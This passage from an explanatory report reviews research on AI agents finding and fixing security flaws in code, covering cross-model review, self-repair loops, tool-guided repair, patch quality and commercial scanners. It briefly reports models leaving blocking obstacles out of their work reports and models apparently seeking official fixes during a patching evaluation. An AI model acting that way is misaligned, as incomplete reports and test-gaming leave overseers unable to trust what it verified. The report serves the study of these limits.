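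Smith describes one flaw that shows how such gaps can arise. A small malformed input could crash any service that used a popular package for handling archive files. Only Mythos found the flaw. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack. These misses don't show that either model was unable to recognise the flaw, and either might have found it in another run.

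Song did measure the overlap between runs. Two fresh reviews by Opus shared 52% of all the errors that either found, while reviews by Opus and an outside model shared 37% to 46%. Changing the model led to different findings, but the effect was much smaller than Echo's headline suggests. Song also had three models look for security flaws in two C libraries, telling them to think like an attacker, a defender or a software architect. Different models with the same instructions shared 15% of their findings on average, compared with 23% for the same model with different instructions, so changing the instructions gave much of the variety that changing the model did. However, nobody checked whether those findings were real, so false alarms, which rarely match, may account for some of the variety.

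Other comparisons also show that one model doesn't find everything. In *LLM Code Reviews*, no single model found more than about 64% of the confirmed defects, and a typical one missed about half, although all the reviews used fresh sessions. The security company SRLabs found that four models together covered far more than any one of them on two codebases, and that even a much smaller model added coverage. This matters more in security than elsewhere because an attacker can choose which model to use. If GLM-5.3 can find a flaw that Mythos misses, a clean report from Mythos gives little protection against an attacker who uses GLM-5.3.

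More reviewers also mean more findings to check. The models in Echo's test rated 55 findings as high or critical. Only 31 kept that rating after Echo tried to exploit them. Another 13 didn't work at all, and the other 11 did less damage than the model had reported. GLM-5.3, one of the three models tested, wrote the trial attacks, which may have affected which findings survived. The models' ratings also differed. GLM-5.3 rated one flaw as critical and Mythos rated it as high, while GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Echo finally rated it low. Mythos cost about $303 to run, GPT-5.6 Sol $30 and GLM-5.3 $22.

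Echo's test doesn't compare self-review with cross-model review, since the models were searching established projects and not code they had just written.

### What a test on vulnerabilities would need

An early test seemed to show that models are much better at finding vulnerabilities in each other's code than in their own. In 2023, Ambati, Ridley and colleagues had ChatGPT and Google's Bard solve 133 programming-contest problems for *Navigating (in)security of AI-generated code*. Static analysers and a manual check found all the C programs vulnerable. ChatGPT recognised 7% of its own C programs as vulnerable and 60% of Bard's. Bard, according to the paper, recognised none of its own and 71.9% of ChatGPT's.

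Bard's 0% doesn't fit the rest of the data. In the same table, Bard called 330 of its 370 C programs vulnerable. All 370 were vulnerable, so the formula that Ambati and colleagues use elsewhere gives 89%, which is higher than Bard's score on ChatGPT's code. In Java and Python, neither model did better on the other's programs than on its own. For example, ChatGPT recognised 90.6% of its own vulnerable Java programs and 79.1% of Bard's. Bard called all but one of its own Java and Python programs insecure, so its perfect recall on them means little. ChatGPT's reviews of C are therefore the only clear case in which a model did better on the other's code, and both models are now long out of date.

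A later test by Dolcetti and colleagues also covered every pairing of four older models. It found no difference, but the models did too poorly at the task for the result to reveal much. No published experiment has compared current models this way on vulnerabilities.

Such an experiment would need at least two capable models that each write code and then review both models' code, so that the cross-model advantage doesn't depend on which model is stronger. The vulnerabilities should be ones the models wrote during ordinary tasks, each confirmed by a working attack. Planted flaws may be easier to find, and they can't show whether a model overlooks the mistakes it tends to make. Each review should use a fresh session, with the same instructions and the same information about the task. Otherwise self-attribution bias would put self-review at a disadvantage, and a reviewer that had seen the original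 request would have an advantage over one that hadn't.

The test would also need safe versions of the same programs to measure false alarms, since Caridad's experience with GPT-5.5 shows how easily a change of instructions can raise recall. A fair comparison would measure each model's recall at the same false-alarm rate and give credit only when the model names the actual flaw. Each model should also review the code at least twice, so that researchers can compare one review from each model with two reviews from the same model.

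Researchers should report results separately for each kind of flaw, since a second model may help with a missing size check but not with a permission rule that nobody wrote down. That requires testing many vulnerabilities. If the true difference is as large as Greptile's, with recall of about 52% in self-review and 61% in cross-model review, researchers would need roughly 470 reviews of each type for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. They would need somewhat fewer if both models examine the same flaws. Blain and Noiseux's self-review test included 89 reviews.

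## Does the code get safer when the agent fixes what it finds?

Code usually gets somewhat safer if the agent works from an outside tool's findings and stops after a few rounds of repairs. When a model keeps revising code on its own judgement, the number of vulnerabilities can increase. Complicated vulnerabilities are even harder to fix. In a 2026 experiment on six of them, fewer than a third of the patches by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were clean fixes, even when the models had correct information about the flaw.

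### Where the repair loop can fail

In self-repair, a model writes code, criticises it, revises it, and then either stops or repeats the process. This can fail in several ways on the invoice page from earlier, where any logged-in customer can download anyone's invoices. The model may not notice the flaw. It may notice that strangers could see invoices but blame the login and require longer passwords. If it diagnoses the flaw correctly, it may add an ownership check to the page but forget the link in customers' emails that fetches the same file. While rewriting the page, it may remove another check that worked. It may also stop as soon as its own test passes, even though the email link still lacks the ownership check.

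The losses at each step compound. If a model notices 75% of the flaws in its code, correctly diagnoses 90% of those and completely fixes 80% of the ones it correctly diagnosed, it removes 54% of the flaws (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8).

False alarms also do more harm when the agent tries to fix what it finds, because it changes code that had nothing wrong with it. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 broke more of Claude's contest programs than it repaired.

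Whether code improves over many rounds therefore depends partly on how good it was to begin with. Let *v* be the share of programs that are vulnerable. If each round repairs a share *p* of the vulnerable programs and puts a flaw into a share *q* of the safe ones, the vulnerable share after the round is

*v*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *v*)*q*,

and over many rounds it settles at *q* / (*p* + *q*). With *p* = 30% and *q* = 5%, that is about 14%. If 40% of the programs are vulnerable at the start, one round lowers the share to 31%. If none are, one round raises it to 5%. The same loop can look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another.

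*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) found that models' self-repair was limited by how well they criticized their own code. The study had Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repair programs that had failed tests, and compared this with using the same amount of compute to write new programs. The gains from repair were often modest and sometimes absent. They grew substantially when a stronger model wrote the criticism, and GPT-4 did better with criticism from people than with its own. In these ordinary programming problems, a failed test showed that something was wrong. A model auditing its own code for security often has no such signal, so the quality of its criticism probably matters even more.

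### Revising code without outside feedback

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started from ten security-critical programs in C and Java in which static analysers and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o then revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, with no human intervention between rounds, which produced 400 new versions. The researchers checked every version for vulnerabilities with static analysers and by hand.

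Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The original programs had no known critical vulnerabilities, so this increase must be measured from an earlier round. Across all severities, programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three.

| Instruction to GPT-4o | Vulnerabilities | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
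| "Make it better" | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

Only the last instruction resembles self-repair, and it accounts for about a tenth of the 387 vulnerabilities. Most of the others appeared while GPT-4o was adding features or speeding up the code. For example, it removed a check on data size to make the code faster. The headline figure therefore mainly measures how security changes when developers ask for changes other than security fixes.

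The 38 vulnerabilities under the security instruction are still a warning. The programs had no known flaws to begin with, so GPT-4o could mostly just keep them safe or make them worse. It often replaced standard encryption functions with its own or used them incorrectly. It also added layers of encryption and validation that didn't fit together, and some of its protections were out of date. Across all the instructions, programs that grew more complex tended to gain more vulnerabilities.

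*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-4o, on 96 chains of successive revisions. After ten rounds, 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities than at the start. With explicit instructions to harden the code, the figure was 28.6%. The pattern also appeared in other models. Chen and colleagues think that models balance security against speed, features and tidiness in every round, and that a security requirement stated only in the prompt gradually loses influence. A model may then remove a security check while simplifying the code around it.

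Both experiments show that repeatedly asking a model to improve security can add flaws to code that was sound. But the 28.6% figure doesn't show that security instructions make the average program less safe, because a chain counts as worse whether it gained one minor flaw or ten serious ones, and the rate doesn't include how many chains improved. GPT-4o is also an old model, and agents today rarely make ten revisions without running any tests.

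### Repairs guided by a tool

Results are better when a static analyser identifies what the model should fix. Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, gave five open models 1,404 programming requests in eight languages. Meta's Insecure Code Detector, a static analyser, searched each program for known patterns of insecure code. The models then went through three rounds of Reflexion, a method in which a model revises its latest attempt using all its earlier attempts and the feedback on each.

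| Model | First version: not flagged (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 72.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 | 84.5 |
| Codestral 22B | 71.9 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 71.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 69.6 | 75.1 | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 68.3 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 72.5 |

On average, the share of programs that the detector passed rose from 70.7% to 79.4%, with more than two-thirds of the gain in the first round. In that round, Qwen2.5-Coder repaired about three in ten of its flagged programs and introduced a new flaw into fewer than one in a hundred of the others. After three rounds, 15.5% of its programs were flagged, compared with about 11% if both rates had stayed the same. The model fixed the easy flaws first and made little progress on the rest, even with the tool's hints. New flaws became slightly more common in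 later rounds, so Datta and colleagues recommend one round by default and more only for programs that are still flagged.

Yan and colleagues examined how much explanation a model needs. They ran CodeQL on each program and gave the model either the raw finding or GPT-4o's explanation of it with steps for fixing the flaw. All the models wrote fewer programs with the targeted vulnerability after feedback. GPT-4o improved the most, with reductions of 7.3%, 15.7% and 8.7% on three benchmarks. Explanations helped more than raw findings on two of the benchmarks, mainly for models that follow instructions well. On the third, which has real-world tasks with several weaknesses each, explanations had no consistent advantage.

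In another version of the experiment, each model wrote its own explanation of CodeQL's finding before repairing the code. This also reduced vulnerabilities on average, and the strongest models did as well with their own explanations as with GPT-4o's. These models apparently needed more help noticing the flaw than understanding it. Results from Dolcetti and colleagues support this. The much older models they tested repaired 59% of correctness problems and 89% of safety issues when given reports from tests and a static analyser.

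Outside feedback helps because a static analyser's rules and the result of a test don't depend on the model's weights. Analysers and tests miss flaws too, but there is no reason for them to miss the same ones as the model. Kadam cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which concluded that self-correction "works well in tasks that can use reliable external feedback".

A model's own criticism can still help. According to Yan and colleagues, when Tony and colleagues compared ways to prompt GPT models for secure code, having the model criticise and improve its own program worked best. But further rounds have little new information to add once the first has brought out the knowledge that the model didn't use while writing, while an analyser can at least check each new version.

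*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) tested whether tool-guided repair damages infrastructure code, the files that describe servers, storage and access permissions for a cloud provider to set up automatically. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote files for 458 tasks under various instructions and settings. One tool checked each version's syntax, and another, Checkov, checked its security settings. The model then had up to five rounds to correct the errors. The final data set has 5,968 runs.

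The average share of security checks passed rose from 73.2% in the first versions to 83.1% after three rounds, then fell to 82.6% after five. Runs that passed every check ended early, so the later averages come from the harder cases, and the small drop doesn't necessarily mean that individual files got worse.

How often a repair broke something depends heavily on the definition. By a loose count, 13.8% of runs had at least one security check that passed in one round and failed in the next. By a strict count, only 3.3% did. The strict count can miss real damage. If a file defines two encrypted storage areas and a repair leaves one unencrypted, the strict count excludes this because the encryption check still passes for the other area. The loose count includes it, but can also count damage where there was none. If only one area was encrypted to begin with and the repair changed neither, the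 loose count would still include the file, because the check passed for one area before the repair and failed for the other afterward. The true rate probably lies between the two figures.

About 37% of the failures in the loose count disappeared later in the run, usually in the next round. Rounds that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other rounds. In most cases the model had added, removed or renamed whole blocks while fixing an error, and lost a security setting in the process. Human programmers also introduce vulnerabilities while fixing other bugs, and Agyekum and Santos cite 78 such cases at Mozilla. A repair that changes only the faulty lines is safer than a rewrite, although some vulnerabilities can't be fixed that way.

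### Repairing one program or choosing among several

Instead of paying for repairs, a developer could spend the same money on generating several new versions of the program and keep the best. Kadam compared the two approaches in a re-evaluation of ten techniques on four models, with budgets of four, eight and sixteen calls. In best-of-*n*, the model writes *n* versions and a ranking program picks one, mainly using a static analyser's findings. In self-refinement, the model uses the same number of calls to criticise and revise a single program.

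Best-of-*n* matched or beat self-refinement, a separate reviewer agent and several other techniques in at least 13 of every 16 comparisons. These comparisons used measures that the ranking program did not optimise, including two benchmarks that test whether code both works and is secure. Self-refinement often improved on a single attempt, but much of that gain came from the extra model calls rather than the criticism.

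Kadam also ran 66 techniques from the literature on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Fifty-one of them did better than a single attempt on the quality they were designed to improve. Only one beat best-of-*n* by more than the margin of error, while 22 did worse. With 95% intervals, we would expect one or two of the 66 to come out ahead by chance if all were as good as best-of-*n*.

Best-of-*n* can only choose a secure version if the model has written one. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of being secure, four attempts would include at least one secure version 97% of the time. But attempts by one model are far from independent, and Rahman and colleagues found that when one working version is insecure, the others usually are too. In such cases, another attempt at the original request probably won't help, but giving the model an outside finding that identifies the flaw can.

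The ranking program can also choose badly. With two Gemma models, the chosen version failed hidden tests more often as the number of versions grew. More versions make it more likely that one will score well for the wrong reason. The ranking program also relies on a static analyser, so the success of best-of-*n* isn't evidence that a model can pick the most secure of its own programs unaided.

### Fewer warnings may not mean safer code

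Most studies of tool-guided repair, including those by Datta et al. and Yan et al., use the same analyser to give feedback and to score the result. This exaggerates the benefit whenever a change removes the warning but not the flaw.

Suppose a project has 100 vulnerabilities, of which the analyser can recognise 40. Repair removes 36 of these but adds 10 that the analyser can't recognise. Warnings fall by 90%, from 40 to 4, but vulnerabilities fall only from 100 to 74. The gap between the two drops can be large for some kinds of flaw, such as the overflows that CodeQL missed in Blain and Noiseux's study. Removing a feature also removes its warnings. Datta and colleagues checked that each answer was complete code, but not that it still worked as intended.

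In Kadam's results, repair guided by an analyser beat best-of-*n* only on the number of issues reported by that same analyser. A language model acting as judge rated the repaired code lower for all four models. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, this kind of repair lowered the share of correct programs by up to 9.94 percentage points. The loss didn't appear on recent contest problems, so it may be partly specific to HumanEval+, whose problems the models have probably seen in training. Security techniques in general reduced warnings far more often than they raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

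Most studies would miss such side effects, because only 70 of the 628 that Kadam reviewed measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Nearly three in ten of the reported gains came without any information on whether the code still worked.

Chen and colleagues tried using the analyser as a gate, rejecting any revision that added a warning. They measured latent degradation, where a revision removes or weakens a protection without triggering a warning. For example, deleting a permission check may leave no suspicious line for the analyser to find. Latent degradation affected 12.5% of chains without the gate and 20.8% with it. If each figure covers 96 chains, that is 12 chains against 20, a difference that could easily be chance. The gate didn't solve the problem, but these results aren't strong evidence that it made things worse.

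Chen and colleagues' own system adds more conditions. It first lists the parts of a program that protect it, such as functions that validate input or check permissions. It then rejects any revision that removes a protected part, fails the tests, adds a warning or changes too much code at once. After a rejection, the model tries again or goes back to the earlier version. With this system, latent degradation fell to 2.1% of chains. Chen and colleagues also report that no accepted revision added a warning, but that is true by definition because the system rejects revisions that do. The 2.1% figure is more informative, though a language model made the judgement, so the figure leaves out flaws that such models tend to overlook.

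### Patching six complicated vulnerabilities

Checking whether a model has completely repaired a vulnerability requires examining the code and everything the patch might have changed. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet attempted this at the password-manager company 1Password in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (the acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"). They used six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Fixing each one required changes in several places. The models received descriptions of flaws that people had already found, so the experiment tests whether models can repair vulnerabilities, not whether they can find them.

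GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 either wrote a patch in one attempt, revised it with the help of a validator, or explored the project freely. The prompts also varied, and some included wrong information about the cause or the right fix. The models produced 6,480 patches, but Mierczuk and colleagues excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026, figures updated in October), 26.0% of the remaining patches were clean fixes. Another 20.1% closed the vulnerability but changed something unrelated, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. The share of clean fixes was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. These figures pool the three modes, so they don't show whether models did better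 when they could check and revise their patches.

In self-repair, the model supplies its own guidance, so a model that misdiagnoses a flaw in its code is in the same position as one given a misleading bug report.

Even among patches that closed the vulnerability, more than a third were fragile because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code without removing the danger. For example, in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that evaluated it as code. Both models often filtered certain characters out of the input. The sound fix was to replace the component with a restricted one, so it no longer mattered which characters got through.

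Language models also graded the patches. The model that had written a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it too, and the researchers averaged the two results because the models differed in how they graded their own work. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, highlights figures from deep in the paper. The automated grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. In 248 of 783 patches for the Linux vulnerability, the models had put back a known off-by-one error, in which a calculation is out by one, and the graders detected it in 24 of those patches.

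The graders missed this error because they treated the kernel maintainers' fix as the correct answer, and that fix contained the same error, which the maintainers corrected shortly afterwards. The misses therefore don't prove that the models were unable to recognise the error, but they do mean that the paper's original figure of 4.5% for patches with new vulnerabilities was too low. Adding the 224 missed cases would raise it to about 8%. The graders also passed many patches that only moved the Chrome vulnerability elsewhere, so the 26.0% figure for clean fixes may be too high.

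Other critics think the experiment was unfair to the models. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) summarises a review by Trail of Bits, a security company that had worked with OpenAI on patching open-source software. Trail of Bits objected that some prompts forbade testing or told the model to apply the wrong fix, and that the models ran at default reasoning settings. By its count, 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the exploit that came with the task. Hussain (2026), who used to work at Trail of Bits, adds in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that the paper reporting the experiment has arithmetic errors and ignores earlier research on AI patching.

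The 86% and the 26% measure different things. A patch can block one exploit but leave another way to reach the same flaw, as in the Spring AI example. Trail of Bits itself says that blocking an exploit isn't a full repair. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same weakness in benchmarks, whose scores often don't distinguish between stopping a crash and fixing the bug that caused it.

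PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, is probably a better guide to how often repairs succeed. According to Wheeler, it is designed to keep models from relying on remembered fixes. It also checks that each patch removes the vulnerability itself, not just the example exploit, and leaves the program working. The agents succeeded about half the time, and the best one succeeded on 59% of the tasks. There were 67 vulnerabilities that no agent could repair.

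## Do stronger models and tools that run the code change the answer?

Stronger models find more vulnerabilities, and agents that run the code can rule out many false alarms. But a clean report still isn't reliable, because attacking the running program usually tests only possible flaws that the agent has already identified.

### Serious flaws in well-tested software

The self-review experiments probably understate what a good agent can do in late 2026. Many of the models tested are out of date, and in most of the experiments the model only read the code. A current agent can also run the program, attack it and look at what happens.

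Models have also found serious flaws in software that experts had examined for years. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview to help them secure their software, a programme it called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Mozilla shipped 271 fixes in that month's Firefox release with the model's help, more than 20 times its monthly average. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports a later search of 25 projects that led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers.

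An agent that can do this can probably also spot many kinds of flaw, such as a missing check, in a few hundred lines it has just written. But these successes come mainly from code that other people wrote, so they don't show whether a model overlooks the mistakes it tends to make itself. They also don't show how many vulnerabilities the model missed. Mozilla had already fixed vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 found in March when, a month later, the stronger model found many more. Opus 4.6 may have searched less thoroughly, but its March findings were incomplete.

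Some of the largest numbers include unchecked findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw in code from exploiting it, which means working out how to make the code go wrong in a way that benefits an attacker. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

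The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for this skill that left the best models room to improve, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. However, Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

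The best test was curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that several AI scanners had already searched. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the earlier tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find. But curl may still contain many flaws that all of these tools miss.

Anthropic cites CyberGym as a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, and models' scores on it rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But a reviewer has to find vulnerabilities without a description of them, while CyberGym, according to Epoch AI, gives the model a description of a known vulnerability and tests whether it can write code that triggers it.

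Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) shows how much a hint helps. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, took two flaws that Mythos Preview had found in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Five other models looked for each flaw eight times in the whole file and eight times in the flawed function alone. The table shows how often three of these models named the right function as their main finding and explained a substantial part of the flaw.

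| Flaw | Model | Whole file | Flawed function only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| FreeBSD | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| FreeBSD | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| OpenBSD | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| OpenBSD | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| OpenBSD | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

These models are older than today's best, and Mythos Preview had found both flaws without being pointed to the function, so capability matters. Self-review also has an advantage here, because the agent can focus on the lines it just changed. That helps less when the flaw depends on code elsewhere in the project, such as the link in customers' emails that fetches the same invoice as the web page.

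### From threat model to report

OpenAI's Codex Security and Anthropic's Claude Security both start by building a threat model, a description of who might attack the system and what they could reach. According to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*, the threat model includes the places where an attacker could get in and the data that needs protection. For the invoice page, it might record that customers log in over the internet and that invoices are private.

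Codex Security then searches the whole project or a single change for possible flaws, such as the page never checking who owns an invoice. It tries to reproduce each flaw in an environment isolated from real customers and their data. For the invoice flaw, it could create two test customers, log in as the first and request the second's invoice. If the download works, the agent reports the flaw with its evidence and proposes a patch, and a person decides whether to apply it.

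Claude Security follows similar steps. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* describes a team of Claude agents that maps the project, builds a threat model, looks for vulnerabilities and independently reviews every finding before reporting it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, Claude re-examines each result to prove or disprove it. The reviewing agents may run on the same weights as the agent that proposed the finding, so their review is weaker confirmation than a successful attack.

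People can use the threat model to record rules that the code doesn't contain. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* advises users to edit it when the findings miss areas they care about. But the agent writes the first draft from the code, so if the code lets every employee see all invoices, the draft may treat that as intended. Only someone who knows the company's rules can correct it.

Both agents can review pull requests. Smith (2026) reports in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* that Claude Security now uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, to add findings and suggested fixes to the pull request. Anthropic also has Claude check its own edits as it writes, before other agents examine the pull request. If Claude and the other agents all use the same model, the code gets a same-session review followed by a fresh-session review.

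Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* that Claude Ship, which Anthropic launched in beta in November 2026, can also approve changes under a set policy. Agents from one company can therefore fix, review and approve a change. GitHub's AI reviewer has less power, because its findings are advisory and can't block a merge (GitHub, *AI Scan for pull requests generally available*, 2026).

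### What running the code can prove

A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw because the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion of the code. If one customer can download another's invoice, the page is insecure even if every reviewer called it safe.

Models that only read code often report flaws that aren't there. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether models could recognise that a patch had fixed the FreeBSD flaw. Fort's company, AISLE, runs its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Six models, most of them with downloadable weights, examined the flawed function and the patched one three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version but also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched version. Some reported that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative number, although the program stores that value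 in a form that can't be negative.

Fort's models had no tools and saw only one function, so current agents would probably do better.

In other cases, running the code would settle the question. Fort also used a short Java program that seems to put a user's input into a database query. The program puts the input in a list between two fixed words, removes the first word and reads the second item, which is now the other fixed word. The input therefore never reaches the query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and many other models misread the list operations and reported a vulnerability. One run with a test input would have shown the fixed word in the query.

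Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it is good at writing exploits and can use them to check its findings. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false alarm rates fell by more than half during early testing. Over 30 days, the agent scanned 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) and reported 792 critical flaws. OpenAI cites the low rate of critical findings, under 0.1% of commits, as a sign that the agent produces little noise. But the rate would also be low if the agent missed most critical flaws, and OpenAI doesn't report what share of real flaws it catches.

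Confirmation can't increase recall. If an agent proposes a share *g* of the real flaws, confirms a share *c* of those and reports only the ones it confirmed, then

recall = *g* × *c*,

which can't be higher than *g*. Suppose again that 40 of 100 changes are vulnerable, and that the agent proposes 28 of the 40 flaws but also flags 12 sound changes.

| What happens to the findings | Reports that are real | Clean reports that are wrong |
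|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 28 of 40 (70%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Confirmation removes every false alarm and keeps every real flaw | 28 of 28 (100%) | 12 of 72 (17%) |
| Confirmation removes every false alarm but also 4 real flaws | 24 of 24 (100%) | 16 of 76 (21%) |

Confirmation saves the people who read the reports a lot of work, but it hardly changes how far they can trust a clean one.

The last row matters because a failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The isolated environment may lack a service the attack needs, or the agent may not be good enough at writing exploits. Semgrep warns that keeping only exploitable findings discards real flaws. OpenAI says Codex Security validates findings "where possible", so a finding without a working attack may still be real.

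Running the code can also help an agent search for flaws. According to Fort, Anthropic's setup for Mythos Preview lets the model test its ideas on a running program, with a tool that detects memory errors as they occur. The tool can catch errors the model didn't expect, but it wouldn't catch the flaw in the invoice page, because nothing crashes when the page shows someone else's invoice.

### The same scan five times

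Snyk (2026) used its VulnBench JS 1.0 benchmark to measure how much an agent's findings vary between identical runs. Snyk sells a competing static analyser, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It had five configurations of Claude models search each of ten small JavaScript applications five times, for a total of 250 runs, and compared their findings with 44 from its own analyser. A finding counted as a match if it named the right type of vulnerability, even on the wrong line.

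The models produced 161 findings outside Snyk's list, counted separately for each configuration. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 appeared in all five. Based on Snyk's figures, an average run would include about 44% of the extra findings its configuration produced over five runs. Findings on the list were much more stable, with 134 of 158 appearing in every run.

| Configuration | Recall against Snyk's list (%) | Precision against Snyk's list (%) | Extra findings | In one run only | In all five runs |
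|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, medium | 68.0 | 91.5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 68.2 | 89.8 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 71.4 | 69.6 | 36 | 17 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 80.9 | 62.6 | 60 | 37 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 81.3 | 58.6 | 54 | 25 | 5 |

The recall and precision figures measure agreement with Snyk's product, which also makes mistakes. In one application, all 25 runs reported a vulnerability to a database attack that Snyk's analyser had missed and that Snyk now thinks is probably real. In another, all 25 runs reported the same kind of vulnerability in a function that only prints the query and returns an empty list, with no database to attack. A model can therefore repeat a false alarm in every run. Trying both attacks would have shown whether each one worked.

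Models can also miss the same flaws every time. In the largest application, Opus 4.6 on the high setting gave stable results, but it missed every path traversal flaw on Snyk's list in all five runs. Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. If the flaws Snyk listed are real, neither more runs nor a confirmation step would have helped, because the model never reported them.

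A run cost between $0.06 and $0.36, and the most expensive configuration agreed with Snyk's list less than the cheapest did. Routine reviews like these have a tiny budget compared with Project Glasswing's, so Glasswing's results are a poor guide to what routine reviews will find.

The variation matters most when a scan decides whether a change can be merged. *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's command-line scanner, quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that scans with the same configuration can give different results. The guide recommends blocking a merge when the scan finds a flaw above a chosen severity. If each scan has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, a single scan misses it 80% of the time. Five independent scans would catch it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), but they would also produce more false alarms.

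### Is the agent's report accurate?

A report without findings might mean that the agent examined everything and found nothing, or that it skipped half the files or couldn't start the program. The reader can't tell which unless the report accurately describes what the agent did.

Codex Security has some features that help. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes scans that show which files the agent has reviewed and give evidence for each finding. When the agent fixes a flaw, it tries to add a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. If it can't create a reliable test safely, it records a "proof gap" instead of overstating what it verified.

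A list of reviewed files is useful, but an agent can read a file without looking for the flaw it contains, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the archive flaw in Echo's test.

A more capable model also doesn't necessarily give a more complete account of its work. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests, the new models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. In a security audit, such an omission could make an attack that never ran look like one that failed.

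A finding's status can also mislead. Claude Security marks a finding as fixed when a patch lands and reopens the finding if it detects the flaw again (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code*). AI patches for complicated vulnerabilities are often incomplete, so "fixed" may only mean that the agent no longer recognises the flaw.

### More capable but not more independent

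A better model can make self-review much more useful, even though the review is still not independent. Suppose a new model writes a flaw into 10 of 100 changes instead of 40, and recognises 90% of its flaws instead of 70%. If neither model raises false alarms, one in 91 of the new model's clean reports is wrong, compared with one in six of the old model's. An error rate of one in 91 would be good enough for many projects.

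The 90% is an assumption that results on other people's code can't confirm. Upgrading the model changes both the author and the reviewer, and the mistakes a stronger author still makes may be harder to spot. Another review by the same model is unlikely to catch the flaw that gets through in this example, and a different model may miss it too, because capable models tend to make similar errors. A stronger reviewer can help, but the developer may already be using their best model to write the code.

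Running the code adds evidence from outside the model, but its weights still influence which attacks the agent tries and which tests it writes.

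## What does a clean self-audit say about a planted backdoor?

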